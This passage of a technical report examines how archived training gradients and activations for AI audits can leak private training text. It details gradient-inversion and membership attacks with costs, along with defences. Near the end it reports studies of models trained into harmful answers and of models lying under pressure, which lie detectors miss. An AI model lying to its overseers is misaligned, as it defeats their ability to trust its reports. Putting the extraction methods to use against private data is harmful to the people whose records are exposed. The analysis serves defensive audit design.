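*DAGER* reports scores of 99.9 for single reviews on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights and 99.4 for batches of 32 on the 8-billion-weight model, using 16-bit versions of both. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead reduced the precision of the gradients, using Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights. With 32-bit gradients, DAGER scored 93.7 on single passages of 16 tokens and 90.6 on batches of four. Its score fell to zero with gradients stored in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

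The same experiments show that storing an archive in BF16 doesn't make it safe. Kalikman and colleagues built an attack, also called TIGER, that doesn't depend on a strict threshold. For each position in the text, it adjusts an embedding until the vectors it produces are as close as possible to the spans of the first 15 layers all at once, then picks the closest real token. This means that no single layer has to identify the token clearly. On batches of four, TIGER scored 99.1 with 32-bit gradients and 94.5 with BF16. It also tolerates some deliberately added noise, which is a different defence from rounding.

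TIGER needs much more computing power. It starts from 500 random guesses for each token and adjusts each guess 3,000 times, which would total about 1.5 billion adjustments for 1,024 tokens. Much of this work can run in parallel, though.

### How many examples are too many

The example model from the first section has a hidden size of 4,096 and trains on sequences of 1,024 tokens. One sequence easily meets the rank condition, three together (3,072 tokens) still meet it, and four reach the limit exactly. A full batch has 512 sequences and 524,288 tokens, or 128 times the hidden size. Its gradient can fill the entire space, and then every token in the vocabulary passes the test. *SOMP* (2026), one of several papers that try to extend such attacks to larger batches, reports that DAGER already becomes unstable as the gradient approaches full rank.

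The limit is less strict for the list of words than for the whole text. In Llama-style models, a repeated word enters the first attention layer as the same vector each time, so it adds nothing to the rank. Four sequences of ordinary English contain far fewer than 4,096 different tokens. An attacker may therefore still be able to list their words, even when the rank at the second layer is too high to reveal the order.

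Per-example gradients are the most exposed form of gradient because each one stays well below the limit and contains nothing from other examples. An archive of them also keeps the examples separate, so a thief can attack one document at a time and use any labels that help an auditor find a document. An auditor would mainly want these gradients to trace a model's behaviour back to the examples that caused it, which requires the labels.

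The attack also works on text that the model never memorized. A gradient computed on a hospital letter could reveal every word, even if no prompt could extract the letter from the finished model. *DAGER* found little difference in the attack's success between a standard GPT-2 and one trained for two more rounds on the same kind of data, which suggests that gradients from late in a run are about as revealing as earlier ones.

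For models that predict the next token, *DAGER* concludes that receiving undefended gradients is "essentially equivalent to receiving the client data directly". This fairly describes a per-example gradient stored at high precision with a matching checkpoint, so a developer should protect such a file as carefully as the text itself. For hazardous data, exact recovery is more dangerous than a rough reconstruction because it includes the quantities and temperatures in a recipe.

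### Keeping only some layers, or only the norm

A full per-example gradient for the example model takes up 14 GB, so a developer might save only a few layers, but this does little to protect the text. The gradient of a query matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes up about 34 MB at two bytes per number. DAGER needs two of these, so less than half a percent of the full gradient can be enough. *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, by Li, Xu and Dras, also found that the gradients of a single layer, or even of one linear component within it, can leak training text.

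Which layers the developer keeps makes some difference. With only the first query gradient, an attacker on a Llama-style model would learn the words but not their order, which could still reveal a diagnosis or the name of a chemical. If the developer leaves out the first layers and keeps a later one, the attack is slower because the attacker no longer has a short list of candidate tokens. They would have to try all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each of 1,024 positions, about 33 million checks, and run each through all the layers below, whose weights they would also need. But a vector in a later layer depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the attacker can still build the text one token at a time. Leaving out the gradient of the embedding table prevents the attacker from reading the words directly from it, but DAGER doesn't use that gradient.

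Keeping only the gradient's norm removes far more information. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is about 2.01 in the first table. The input (1, 2, 3) has the same length as (2, −1, 3), so with the same errors it would give the same norm. Even a separate norm for each of a few hundred weight matrices would take about a kilobyte, which is too little to encode an arbitrary sequence of 1,024 tokens.

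A norm can still help someone check a guess. An attacker who has the matching checkpoint and knows all of a letter except a date could compute the gradient norm for each possible date and compare it with the stored value. This works only if the stored number is precise enough to tell the dates apart, so rounding the norm to two or three digits would make the attack much harder. Rounding would hardly affect an auditor's search for examples with unusually large gradients.

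## Gradients averaged over a batch, and secure aggregation

A developer who keeps any gradients will most likely keep the average over each batch, since the training software computes it anyway. The DAGER attack fails on these averages once the number of tokens in a batch far exceeds the model's hidden size. Newer attacks rank the possible tokens instead of accepting or rejecting each one, and can recover text from somewhat larger batches.

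### How SOMP separates mixed texts

The attack in *SOMP* relies on the stored gradient being the average of the gradients of the texts in the batch. The attacker can produce many candidate texts and look for a small set whose gradients average to the stored one.

SOMP first builds a pool of likely tokens. An attention layer consists of parallel parts, or heads, each with its own slice of the query matrix. SOMP measures how well every token in the vocabulary fits the gradient of each slice. It favours tokens that fit about equally well across the heads, because a wrong token may match one head by chance. It also uses near-zero values in the gradient of another part of the model, the feed-forward layer, as a clue. It keeps the 960 best tokens for a single text and 3,200 for a batch of 16 or more.

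SOMP builds candidate sentences from this pool one token at a time, keeping several unfinished sentences at each step. It ranks these by how well they fit the second layer's gradient and how fluent they are, as measured by the model's own predictions. It also penalizes repetition so that the candidates are not all alike.

Finally, SOMP computes the gradient of each candidate and selects the few whose weighted sum best matches the stored gradient. Suppose two texts produced a stored average of (1.5, 2, 0), and candidates A, B and C have the gradients (3, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5). SOMP picks B first, because it lines up best with the stored gradient, and gives it a weight of one half. Subtracting half of B leaves (1.5, 0, 0), which is exactly half of A. Nothing is left for C to match, so SOMP leaves it out. Real gradients overlap, so SOMP recalculates all the weights after each choice.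 It stops when almost nothing remains or when it has selected as many texts as the batch contained. Removing this selection step hurt the results more than removing any other part of the attack.

The hardest test used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and IMDB film reviews cut to 512 tokens. The table shows average scores over 50 random batches.

| Attack and score | 1 review | 2 reviews | 4 reviews | 8 reviews | 16 reviews |
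|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER, single words | 99.2 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 69.3 | – |
| SOMP, single words | 99.5 | 98.3 | 94.4 | 88.4 | – |
| DAGER, word pairs | 94.3 | 72.0 | 58.4 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| SOMP, word pairs | 96.5 | 93.6 | 89.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |

The scores for 16 reviews come from a table labelled ROUGE-L, but that table's figures for four and eight reviews are identical to the ROUGE-2 scores elsewhere in the paper. Whichever metric the table reports, SOMP recovers much more than DAGER from the larger batches. DAGER does well on a single long review, so length alone doesn't explain its poorer results on these batches. With several reviews, it tends to merge those with similar openings.

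SOMP makes fewer mistakes, but some of them change the meaning of the text. In a batch of four, it turned the phrase "I cannot stay indifferent", written about a director's films, into "I cannot stay different".

The attack also works on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, and in other languages. With 16 reviews it scored 83.5 in English, 84.4 in Chinese and 72.8 in French. It doesn't need much computing power. With GPT-2, a batch of 16 reviews took between 11 and 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, depending on how many candidates the attack kept.

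*SOMP* says that the attack "still recovers meaningful text" from batches of up to 128 reviews, but gives only a graph for these batches, without exact scores. The claim is hard to assess without knowing how many names, numbers and negations the attack recovered.

### An attack under ordinary training conditions

GRAB, the attack that Feng and colleagues built to work with dropout switched on, alternates between two kinds of search. It first runs ordinary gradient inversion while estimating which parts of the network dropout had disabled, then rearranges the recovered words to better match the observed gradient. The developer in these tests had frozen the embedding table, so the attacker could not read words from the table's gradient.

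The main target was a version of BERT with 110 million weights, and the texts were short CoLA sentences. When the attacker knew neither the labels nor the length of each sentence, GRAB scored 80.7 on single words for batches of two sentences, 65.5 for 16 and 53.8 for 32. In a further test, it scored 45.2 for 64 sentences and 39.7 for 128. The score for word pairs at 128 was only 13.6, so most recovered words did not have the right neighbours.

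Even these scores slightly overstate how well the attack works. Feng and colleagues compare each original sentence with every recovered sentence in the batch and count the best match. In a batch of 128 sentences, some common words will match by chance. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker using GRAB cannot confirm whether a recovered sentence was in the training data.

### Batches of half a million tokens

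Comparing the number of tokens in a batch with the model's hidden size gives a better idea of how thoroughly averaging mixes the text than counting sequences does. The sequence count is a poor guide because a sequence can be a short sentence or several pages.

| Batch | Sequences | Tokens | Tokens divided by hidden size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GRAB test | 128 | roughly 1,000 | 1 to 2 |
| Largest SOMP test with exact scores | 16 | up to 8,192 | up to 2 |
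| Largest SOMP test shown in the graph | 128 | up to 65,536 | up to 16 |
| Example model | 512 | 524,288 | 128 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 512 | 4.2 million | 1,024 |

GRAB's batch of 128 sentences contains about as much text as one of the example model's sequences. SOMP's largest batch has at most 1/8 as many tokens as the example model's batch, and at most 1/64 as many as Olmo 3's. Neither paper tests a full pretraining batch, so neither shows how much an attacker could recover from one.

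SOMP is likely to fail at that size. Half a million tokens of web text probably include most of a 32,000-token vocabulary, so ranking the tokens would rule out very little. The attacker would have to reconstruct 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each from nearly the whole vocabulary. This makes reconstruction unlikely, but a better attack could exist.

Fine-tuning is different because developers often use much smaller batches. A batch of 32 private letters, for instance, falls within the range that SOMP's graph covers. Fine-tuning data is also often the most sensitive text a developer has, so relying on averaging to protect it would be unwise.

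Averaging also protects gradients only if the developer saves them afterward. If 256 processors share a batch of 512 sequences, each first computes a gradient for two sequences. Together, those two sequences have 2,048 tokens, half the example model's hidden size, so DAGER's rank condition holds. A diagnostic tool that records gradients on each processor could save data that leaks far more than the batch gradient, even though both files might have the same name and format.

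### Secure aggregation

Cryptographers developed secure aggregation to compute a sum without revealing the separate numbers to anybody. They designed it for federated learning, in which many parties train one model on their own data and send only updates, such as gradients, to a central server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard, which can learn to predict the next word from people's text messages, but people may not want to upload those messages.

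Suppose parties A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 7 and 1. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, or mask, which one of them adds to its number and the other subtracts from its own. A and B choose 10, A and C choose 4, and B and C choose −3.

| Party | Own number | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +10 and +4 | 19 |
| B | 7 | −10 and −3 | −6 |
| C | 1 | −4 and +3 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 13 |

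The server receives 19, −6 and 0 and adds them to get 13, which is the total of the original numbers because each mask is added once and subtracted once. In the actual protocol, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. A masked number is then equally likely to take any value, so on its own it reveals nothing about the original.

A gradient contains millions or billions of numbers, and each needs its own masks. To avoid exchanging long lists of masks, each pair of users agrees on one short secret, from which both their devices generate the same list. With 1,024 users and about a million 16-bit numbers each, a user sends 1.73 times as much data as without protection. If a device drops out, the others can rebuild its leftover masks from pieces it gave them earlier. A second mask keeps its numbers hidden in case its message was only late.

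The longer version, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), proves that the protocol is secure against both curious and malicious servers. The proof covers what the messages reveal beyond the sum, so an attacker can still learn whatever the sum itself reveals.

### What a sum still gives away

Bonawitz and colleagues give an example of such a leak. The gradients of some weights reveal which words a text contains, so the server can tell from the sum that at least one user typed a given word, but not which user. This matters little for a word like "dinner" but more for the name of a nerve agent.

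A sum over a small group protects even less. With two parties, each can subtract its own number from the sum to get the other's. With three, A and B can together work out that C holds 1. Feng and colleagues point out that five parties with four texts each are equivalent to one batch of 20 texts, so an attacker faces the same problem and SOMP's results also apply to securely aggregated gradients.

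Repeated sums can also isolate a party. If C misses the next round and the other numbers stay the same, the total falls from 13 to 12, so C's number must be 1. Real gradients change from round to round, but an attacker with enough sums and a table of who took part in which round can treat the sums as simultaneous equations. *ScionFL* (2022) cites an attack, gradient disaggregation, that reconstructs such a table. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) cites one of the proposed defences against leaks over several rounds. One possible remedy is to keep the same parties together in every round, so that the difference between two sums never covers less than a whole group.

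An attacker who already has a document may be able to use the sum or average of a batch's gradients for membership inference, which tests whether the document was in the batch. They compute the document's gradient and take its dot product with the stored average. Suppose that all 512 gradients in a batch have length 1. If the document was in the batch, its contribution raises the dot product by 1/512, or about 0.002. The other 511 documents add noise. If their separate dot products vary independently, typically by 0.05, their average also varies by about 0.002, which makes a single test unreliable. If they vary by only 0.005, the document would stand out clearly.

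An archive makes this membership test easier because it contains the gradients of neighbouring steps. With a checkpoint from around that time, an attacker could compute the document's gradient and compare it with the gradients of those batches. Most of the batches did not contain the document, so the attacker would look for one that stands out. *SOMP* and Feng and colleagues measured reconstruction, so their results don't show how well this would work on a real pretraining batch. A developer shouldn't assume that averaging hides whether a patient's letter was in the batch just because it hides the letter's words.

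In federated learning, the server also sends out the model, which makes a stronger attack possible. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that a server can recover one party's update exactly, however many others take part, by sending the parties different versions of the model. For example, the server could give everyone except C a version in which one layer always produces a gradient of zero. The masks still cancel, so the sum for that layer equals C's gradient.

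The usual defense against this attack is to make sure everyone has received the same model, as the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends. The parties could compare short digital fingerprints of their copies before training. The attack does not help a thief who copies an archive after the run.

### Sums in an audit archive

Secure aggregation protects parties who distrust one another. Most AI developers do not have this problem, because they train models on their own servers and already hold all the data. A developer could run the protocol between its own machines, but it would control every mask, and a thief with access to those machines could copy the gradients before they were masked.

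The protocol would suit several hospitals that trained a model together and wanted to keep records for an auditor. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that breaking into the server after the parties have exchanged keys gives an attacker no advantage, even if the server has logged every message. The hospitals could therefore let the server archive the masked messages without exposing their separate gradients, as long as the keys stayed secret.

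A single developer can more simply keep only sums of gradients over many unrelated examples and delete the individual gradients. The sums should not overlap. If the developer stored one sum for a full batch and another for the same batch after deleting a letter, subtracting them would give that letter's gradient. Filling a batch with letters from one hospital would also be a mistake, because the sum would then describe that hospital's patients.

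An auditor can still learn something from the sums. Suppose that the auditor suspects that training taught the model about toxins and has a set of test questions. Let *t* be the gradient of the loss on those questions and *g* the batch gradient. With the plain update rule, one training step changes the loss on the questions by approximately

−η(*g* · *t*)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A large positive dot product means that the step improved the model's answers. The auditor could scan a run for such steps and find out roughly when the model acquired the knowledge.

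The auditor couldn't tell which document was responsible, because the dot product for a batch's stored gradient is the average of the dot products for its examples. One document with a value of 512 among 511 with zero gives an average of 1, and so do 512 documents with a value of 1 each. The first batch might contain a weapons manual, while the second might contain only ordinary chemistry textbooks, and those findings would call for very different responses.

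If the developer has kept the text, the order of the data and a nearby checkpoint, it can recompute the separate gradients for a few suspicious batches under supervision. If it has deleted the text, the protection leaves no way to link gradients to individual documents, and many audits will need that link.

Storage is another obstacle. Summing the gradients over every 1,000 steps would shrink the example run's archive from 27,000 TB to 27 TB and mix 512,000 sequences in each sum, but the sums would add little to ordinary checkpoints. With the plain update rule and a constant learning rate η, the difference between two checkpoints is −η times the sum of the gradients between them. Widely spaced checkpoints therefore already contain much of the information that a safe archive of summed gradients would provide.

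### Disguising the text before training

*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier GRAB paper, proposes a defence that changes the training text instead of the gradients. The method, GHOST, replaces each token with one that has a different meaning but a similar embedding. It takes the token's 70 nearest neighbours and discards those likely to mean much the same, such as "go" for "went". From the rest, it chooses replacements that keep the model's activations as close as possible to those for the original text.

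One sentence in the data was "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations." GHOST changed it to "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions." Ten volunteers compared 50 such pairs and rated their similarity in meaning 1.43 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The defence works well against existing attacks. On emails from the energy company Enron, DAGER's single-word score against the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 fell from 96 to 2. Even when Feng, Ma and colleagues gave attackers the complete disguised text and full knowledge of the method, the highest score was 29. They tested the gradient attacks with one text at a time, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

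The drop in model performance from disguising the text varies widely. The table shows results on ordinary test data after fine-tuning on original or disguised text. DeBERTa is a family of models related to BERT. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better, and a model choosing evenly among five tokens would have a perplexity of 5.

| Model and measure | Original text | Disguised text |
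|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, accuracy on film-review phrases | 92% | 82% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, same test | 94% | 69% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, same test | 94% | 92% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights, perplexity on emails | 3.42 | 5.64 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights, perplexity on emails | 3.48 | 15.27 |

Feng, Ma and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, and their volunteers rated text from the defended models as slightly more fluent than text from the ordinary ones. But the larger Llama model's perplexity more than quadrupled, and a developer could not easily predict such an increase. It would be hard to accept in a commercial model when the developer could delete the gradients instead.

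GHOST also has to disguise the text before training, so it cannot protect gradients that are already in an archive. It relies on the embeddings and activations of a trained model, so it is a method for fine-tuning, not for pretraining from scratch. It also complicates the audit, because a gradient from the sentence above would reflect "THREE kilometers" instead of "six months". To trace it to the source, an auditor would need a file matching each disguised text to its original, and the developer would have to guard that file as carefully as the original text.

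## Compressed gradients kept to trace behaviour to data

A gradient averaged over a batch can show roughly when a model learned something, but an auditor needs a separate gradient for each document to find out which documents the model learned it from. Full gradients take up 14 GB per sequence, too much to keep for a whole training run. Researchers in training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples, compress each gradient to a few megabytes or less. The compressed gradients still work for attribution, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the text a thief could recover from them.

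### Measuring influence

The surest way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. That is far too expensive for millions of examples, so attribution methods estimate the effect from gradients. The auditor starts with the behaviour as text, for instance a harmful answer that the model gave, and computes the gradient of the loss on it, *t*. The dot product *g* · *t* then scores a single training example with gradient *g*, just as it scored a whole batch. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, use a fuller formula, known as an influence function:

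influence = *t*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

*H* is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the contribution of directions in which the loss rises steeply. Removing one training example barely changes the weights in those directions, because the other examples keep them close to their current values.

Long gradients can distort the ranking. Suppose the behaviour's gradient is (3, 4) and two training examples have the gradients (3, 4) and (30, −10). The dot products are 25 and 50, so the second example ranks higher even though the first points in exactly the same direction as the behaviour's gradient. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for the first example and about 0.32 for the second.

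Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, tried to find which document had taught a model the personal details it leaked. Existing methods kept selecting examples with large gradients, but retraining without those examples sometimes changed nothing. Giving less weight to tokens with large gradients made the tracing much more accurate.

### How projection shrinks a gradient

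A layer's gradient is a sum over tokens of inputs multiplied by errors. LoGra, a system built by Choe and colleagues, multiplies every input by one small random matrix and every error by another before combining them. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, reducing the inputs and errors to 64 numbers each shrinks the gradient from 16.8 million numbers to 4,096. Random projection preserves dot products on average, so the compressed gradients can still be used to rank examples. Choe and colleagues also tried choosing the projection directions from the data. This worked better on small image models but worse on GPT-2, so they used random matrices for larger language models.

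The LoGra store for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and one billion tokens of text took up 3.5 TB, almost 900 times as much as the text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) covered all the pretraining data of an 8-billion-weight model. The paper's system, TrackStar, keeps 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million web passages, 87 TB in all.

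*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the projected gradients again. It approximates each layer's small table by one column multiplied by one row, so a 32-by-32 table needs 64 numbers instead of 1,024. For the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, this reduced the store from 1,639 to 81 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB) with a small loss of quality. The method also handled a 70-billion-weight model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

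### How well attribution works

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on simple facts, such as the country where a college is located. At least one of its ten top-ranked passages supported the fact in 51.5% of cases, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary keyword search. But an extra training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer about 2.5 times as much as a step on the keyword search's passages. Text search is therefore better for an auditor looking for a document that contains a recipe, while gradients are more useful for finding what changed the model, which may look unrelated. But some of TrackStar's results were in fact unrelated, such as a gaming podcast listing among its passages for Cadillac's origins in Detroit.

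Li, Le and colleagues compared attribution scores on GPT-2 with the behaviour of models retrained on parts of the data. At similar storage sizes, the correlation was 0.31 for LoGra and 0.34 for their own method (1 would be perfect). *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. An auditor can use the scores to choose which training examples to read, but a high score falls well short of proving that an example caused the behaviour.

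The most relevant safety test concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers from two models trained on insecure code and compared the gradients of those answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 similar but secure code examples. The table shows the AUC, which here is the chance that a random insecure example matches the harmful answers better than a random secure one.

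| Model computing the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After | After, using the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion weights | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

Gradients clearly linked the insecure code to the harmful answers in Mistral, but only weakly in Qwen. Gradients taken before the insecure-code training did little better than chance in either model. This is a serious problem for saving compressed gradients during training, because those from early steps may not reveal what caused a behaviour that appears later. An auditor would want gradients from a checkpoint that already shows the behaviour.

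Reddy and colleagues also used gradients to filter Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by removing the 20% of examples that best matched unsafe answers. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on the remaining data gave harmful answers to an automated attack 37% of the time, down from 47.7% with the full dataset. When another language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the examples, the rate was 47.3%. The examples removed using gradients looked harmless, and many contained error messages from failed Python code. Reddy and colleagues suggest using the method to trace poisoned data, which attackers plant to corrupt a model, but did not test this.

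### What a thief could rebuild

A limited search found no published attack on an attribution store, so what such a store would leak can only be inferred from how these stores work and from attacks on other kinds of gradient.

Projection removes most of the information needed to recover text exactly from gradients. DAGER's span test works only on texts with fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions, and projection to 64 dimensions lowers that limit from 4,096 tokens to 64. A full sequence of 1,024 tokens would fill all 64 dimensions, so every word in the vocabulary would pass the test. A single sentence might still be exposed if the stored gradients included the first layers. *LoRIF* compresses the gradients further, to one direction per layer, which is too little for the test to work on anything longer than a word.

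Size alone doesn't rule out reconstructing the text, because each TrackStar entry takes up 262 KB and a sequence of 1,024 tokens carries only about 2 KB of information. An attacker could try ordinary gradient inversion on the compressed gradient. This would probably be much harder than with a full gradient, but only an experiment could show whether it fails.

### Matching a candidate text

A store is much more vulnerable to someone who already has a text and wants to know whether it was in the training data. They can compute its gradient with the same checkpoint, apply the same projection and look for a match. If the text is there, the two vectors should have a cosine similarity close to 1. Two unrelated random vectors of 65,536 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.004. Gradients of different real texts are more similar than that, but an exact match should still stand out. If the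 developer joined or cut documents before computing the gradients, the attacker also has to guess where.

The matching checkpoint may be easy to get, because LoGra, TrackStar and LoRIF normally compute gradients with the finished model, which anyone can download if the developer has released the weights. The projection matrices, or the random seed that generates them, are likely to be stored beside the gradients, because the auditor needs them for each new question. Storing the matrices or seed elsewhere would make a theft less useful, but someone who recognised many of the stored texts could perhaps work the matrices out.

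This test would give stronger evidence than a membership test on the model alone. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a positive score from a model cannot prove that a developer used one exact record, because similar records produce similar scores. With a stored gradient, an examiner should usually be able to distinguish a text from a version with a few words changed.

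The attacker can also use the store to recover a missing detail from a text they mostly know. Suppose they know all of a 100-token letter except a seven-digit phone number. Trying all 10 million numbers means processing a billion tokens. LoGra processed 4,696 tokens a second on one data-centre GPU with the 8-billion-weight model. At that speed, the job would take about 59 hours and cost around $240, based on the $4 an hour that Choe and colleagues give for such a chip. If the attacker has some of the other words slightly wrong, the best match may still be the right number, but they couldn't be sure.

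A thief without the model could still see which stored examples resemble each other. If they identified one letter from an HIV clinic, they could look for others among its nearest neighbours, but they would still need labels or candidate texts to learn whose letters those were.

The labels on the gradients could be the worst leak. In the sample code that Choe and colleagues provide for language models, each gradient's label is the training text itself. If a developer copied that code unchanged, a thief who took the records could read the text without any further attack. Using random document numbers as labels, and storing the list that matches numbers to documents separately, would avoid this.

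### What experiments on other gradients found

Most published membership tests based on gradients compare a candidate's gradient with an average, which is harder than comparing it with the separate gradients in an attribution store. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) describes a statistical test of whether a known gradient was one of those in an average. The attack in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) takes the cosine similarity between the known gradient and the average. With an attribution store, the attacker doesn't have to deal with noise from the rest of the batch.

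Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues tested a method close to candidate matching on small image and speech models. The attacker saw a gradient from one of five people and had sample data from all five, but not the exact data behind the gradient. The attacker computed a gradient for each person and ranked the five by its distance from the observed gradient. With gradients from several rounds, the AUC was 0.89 for face photographs and 0.68 for voice recordings. An attacker may therefore not need the exact text to learn whose data a gradient came from.

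The same experiments suggest that compression is poor protection. In a test on census records, the attacker tried to infer the gender shared by everyone in a batch and scored 0.94, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting the smallest 99% of the gradient's entries lowered the score only to 0.78 when the attacker knew about the deletion. These figures don't carry over directly to random projection, which discards different information. But attribution works only because projection preserves similarities between gradients, and the attacker relies on those similarities too.

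Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, measured how well an auditor can use gradients to infer whether an example was in the training data, without any gradients saved from training. Their tool, GradAudit, works on models that handle both images and text. The auditor needs the finished model's weights, some examples known to be in the training data and some known not to be. GradAudit computes gradients for the last few layers, splits them into rows and columns, and keeps those that best separate the two groups. It then checks how closely a new example's gradients match the average for the known training examples.

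The AUC ranged from 0.637 to 0.927 across seven set-ups. In two of them the non-members came from a different dataset, so those AUCs may partly reflect differences between the datasets. The table shows the other five.

| Model and data | AUC, loss alone | AUC, GradAudit | Members found at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubmedCLIP, medical images | 0.595 | 0.810 | 26.3% |
| BLIP-ITM, everyday photographs | 0.513 | 0.872 | 49.2% |
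| MiniGPT-v2, everyday photographs | 0.506 | 0.637 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, medical images (fine-tuning) | 0.528 | 0.801 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, fashion images (fine-tuning) | 0.909 | 0.927 | 66.8% |

Gradients usually reveal much more than the loss, although on the fashion images the loss revealed nearly as much. Anyone with the weights and suitable known examples could run this test, so a developer should compare what a store of compressed gradients leaks with what the test already reveals. With the store, an attacker could look for an exact match instead of relying on statistics.

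### Sampling and recomputing

A developer could keep compressed gradients for a random 1% of its training examples. If 6,000 examples of insecure code caused a problem, about 60 of them would be in the sample, probably enough to point an auditor to the right kind of data. But a single weapons manual would have a 99% chance of being left out.

Gradients don't have to be stored, because they can be recomputed from the training text and a checkpoint when a question arises. This takes little compute for fine-tuning data. Reddy and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight GPUs, using a model with 0.6 billion weights and computing gradients for only its last four blocks. Recomputing can also be more accurate. In the GPT-2 comparison by Li, Le and colleagues, EK-FAC stored only 2.1 GiB of statistics and recomputed the training gradients. It had the highest correlation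 with retraining, 0.39, but took 20 hours to answer 487 questions. LoGra took 211 seconds but needed 575 GiB.

Pretraining data is more expensive to process. At LoGra's speed, one pass over a trillion tokens would take about 59,000 GPU-hours and cost about $240,000. The resulting store would fill 3,500 TB and, at the storage price that Choe and colleagues give, cost about $920,000 a year to keep. Keeping it would be cheaper than recomputing it only if auditors needed the gradients more often than about every three months. Compressing the store twentyfold, as *LoRIF* did for Olmo 3, would cut the yearly cost to about $46,000 and make keeping it the cheaper choice again.

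*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need stored per-example gradients. It adjusts the model slightly towards and away from an output, then measures how the loss on each training example changes. The developer could give the auditor the resulting ranking and delete the rest.

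The case for keeping compressed gradients permanently is weakest after the developer has deleted the training text. An auditor who searches the gradients then gets only a document number or, at best, the name of a source, and cannot read the document itself. Yet someone who kept a copy of a deleted letter could still use the gradients to test whether the letter had been in the training data.

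## Activations saved from inside the model

Activations can help an auditor check whether a model's outward behaviour matches its internal processing, for instance whether an answer is a lie. Gradients help with a different task, finding the documents behind a behaviour. Activations also leak text more readily than batch gradients do. A model computes a separate activation for each token, so large batches give no protection, and researchers have recovered whole texts from the activations of a single layer.

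### What auditors gain

Developers and auditors disagree about how much of a model's internals an auditor needs to see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by simulating three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts the answer to the audit's question from what the auditor can see. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and the level of access to the model. The lowest level was the model's output alone. Higher levels added its numerical scores, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

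The fairness audit estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. It makes sense that access helped less, because the gap is a property of the outputs.

In the manipulation audit, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. On average, adding the numerical score raised the AUC by 0.08, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it kept details of the input that later layers had lost.

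The lie-detection audit used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. For this task, the layer nearest the output was the most useful, and each additional layer raised the AUC by 0.01 or less. The table shows the average AUC.

| Auditor's access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A hundred transcripts with activations from one hidden layer were therefore slightly more useful than 3,000 transcripts without activations. But the probes were trained on models that had been told to deceive, and they did much worse on other kinds of lies. For probes that used every layer and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the models lied by changing an answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.

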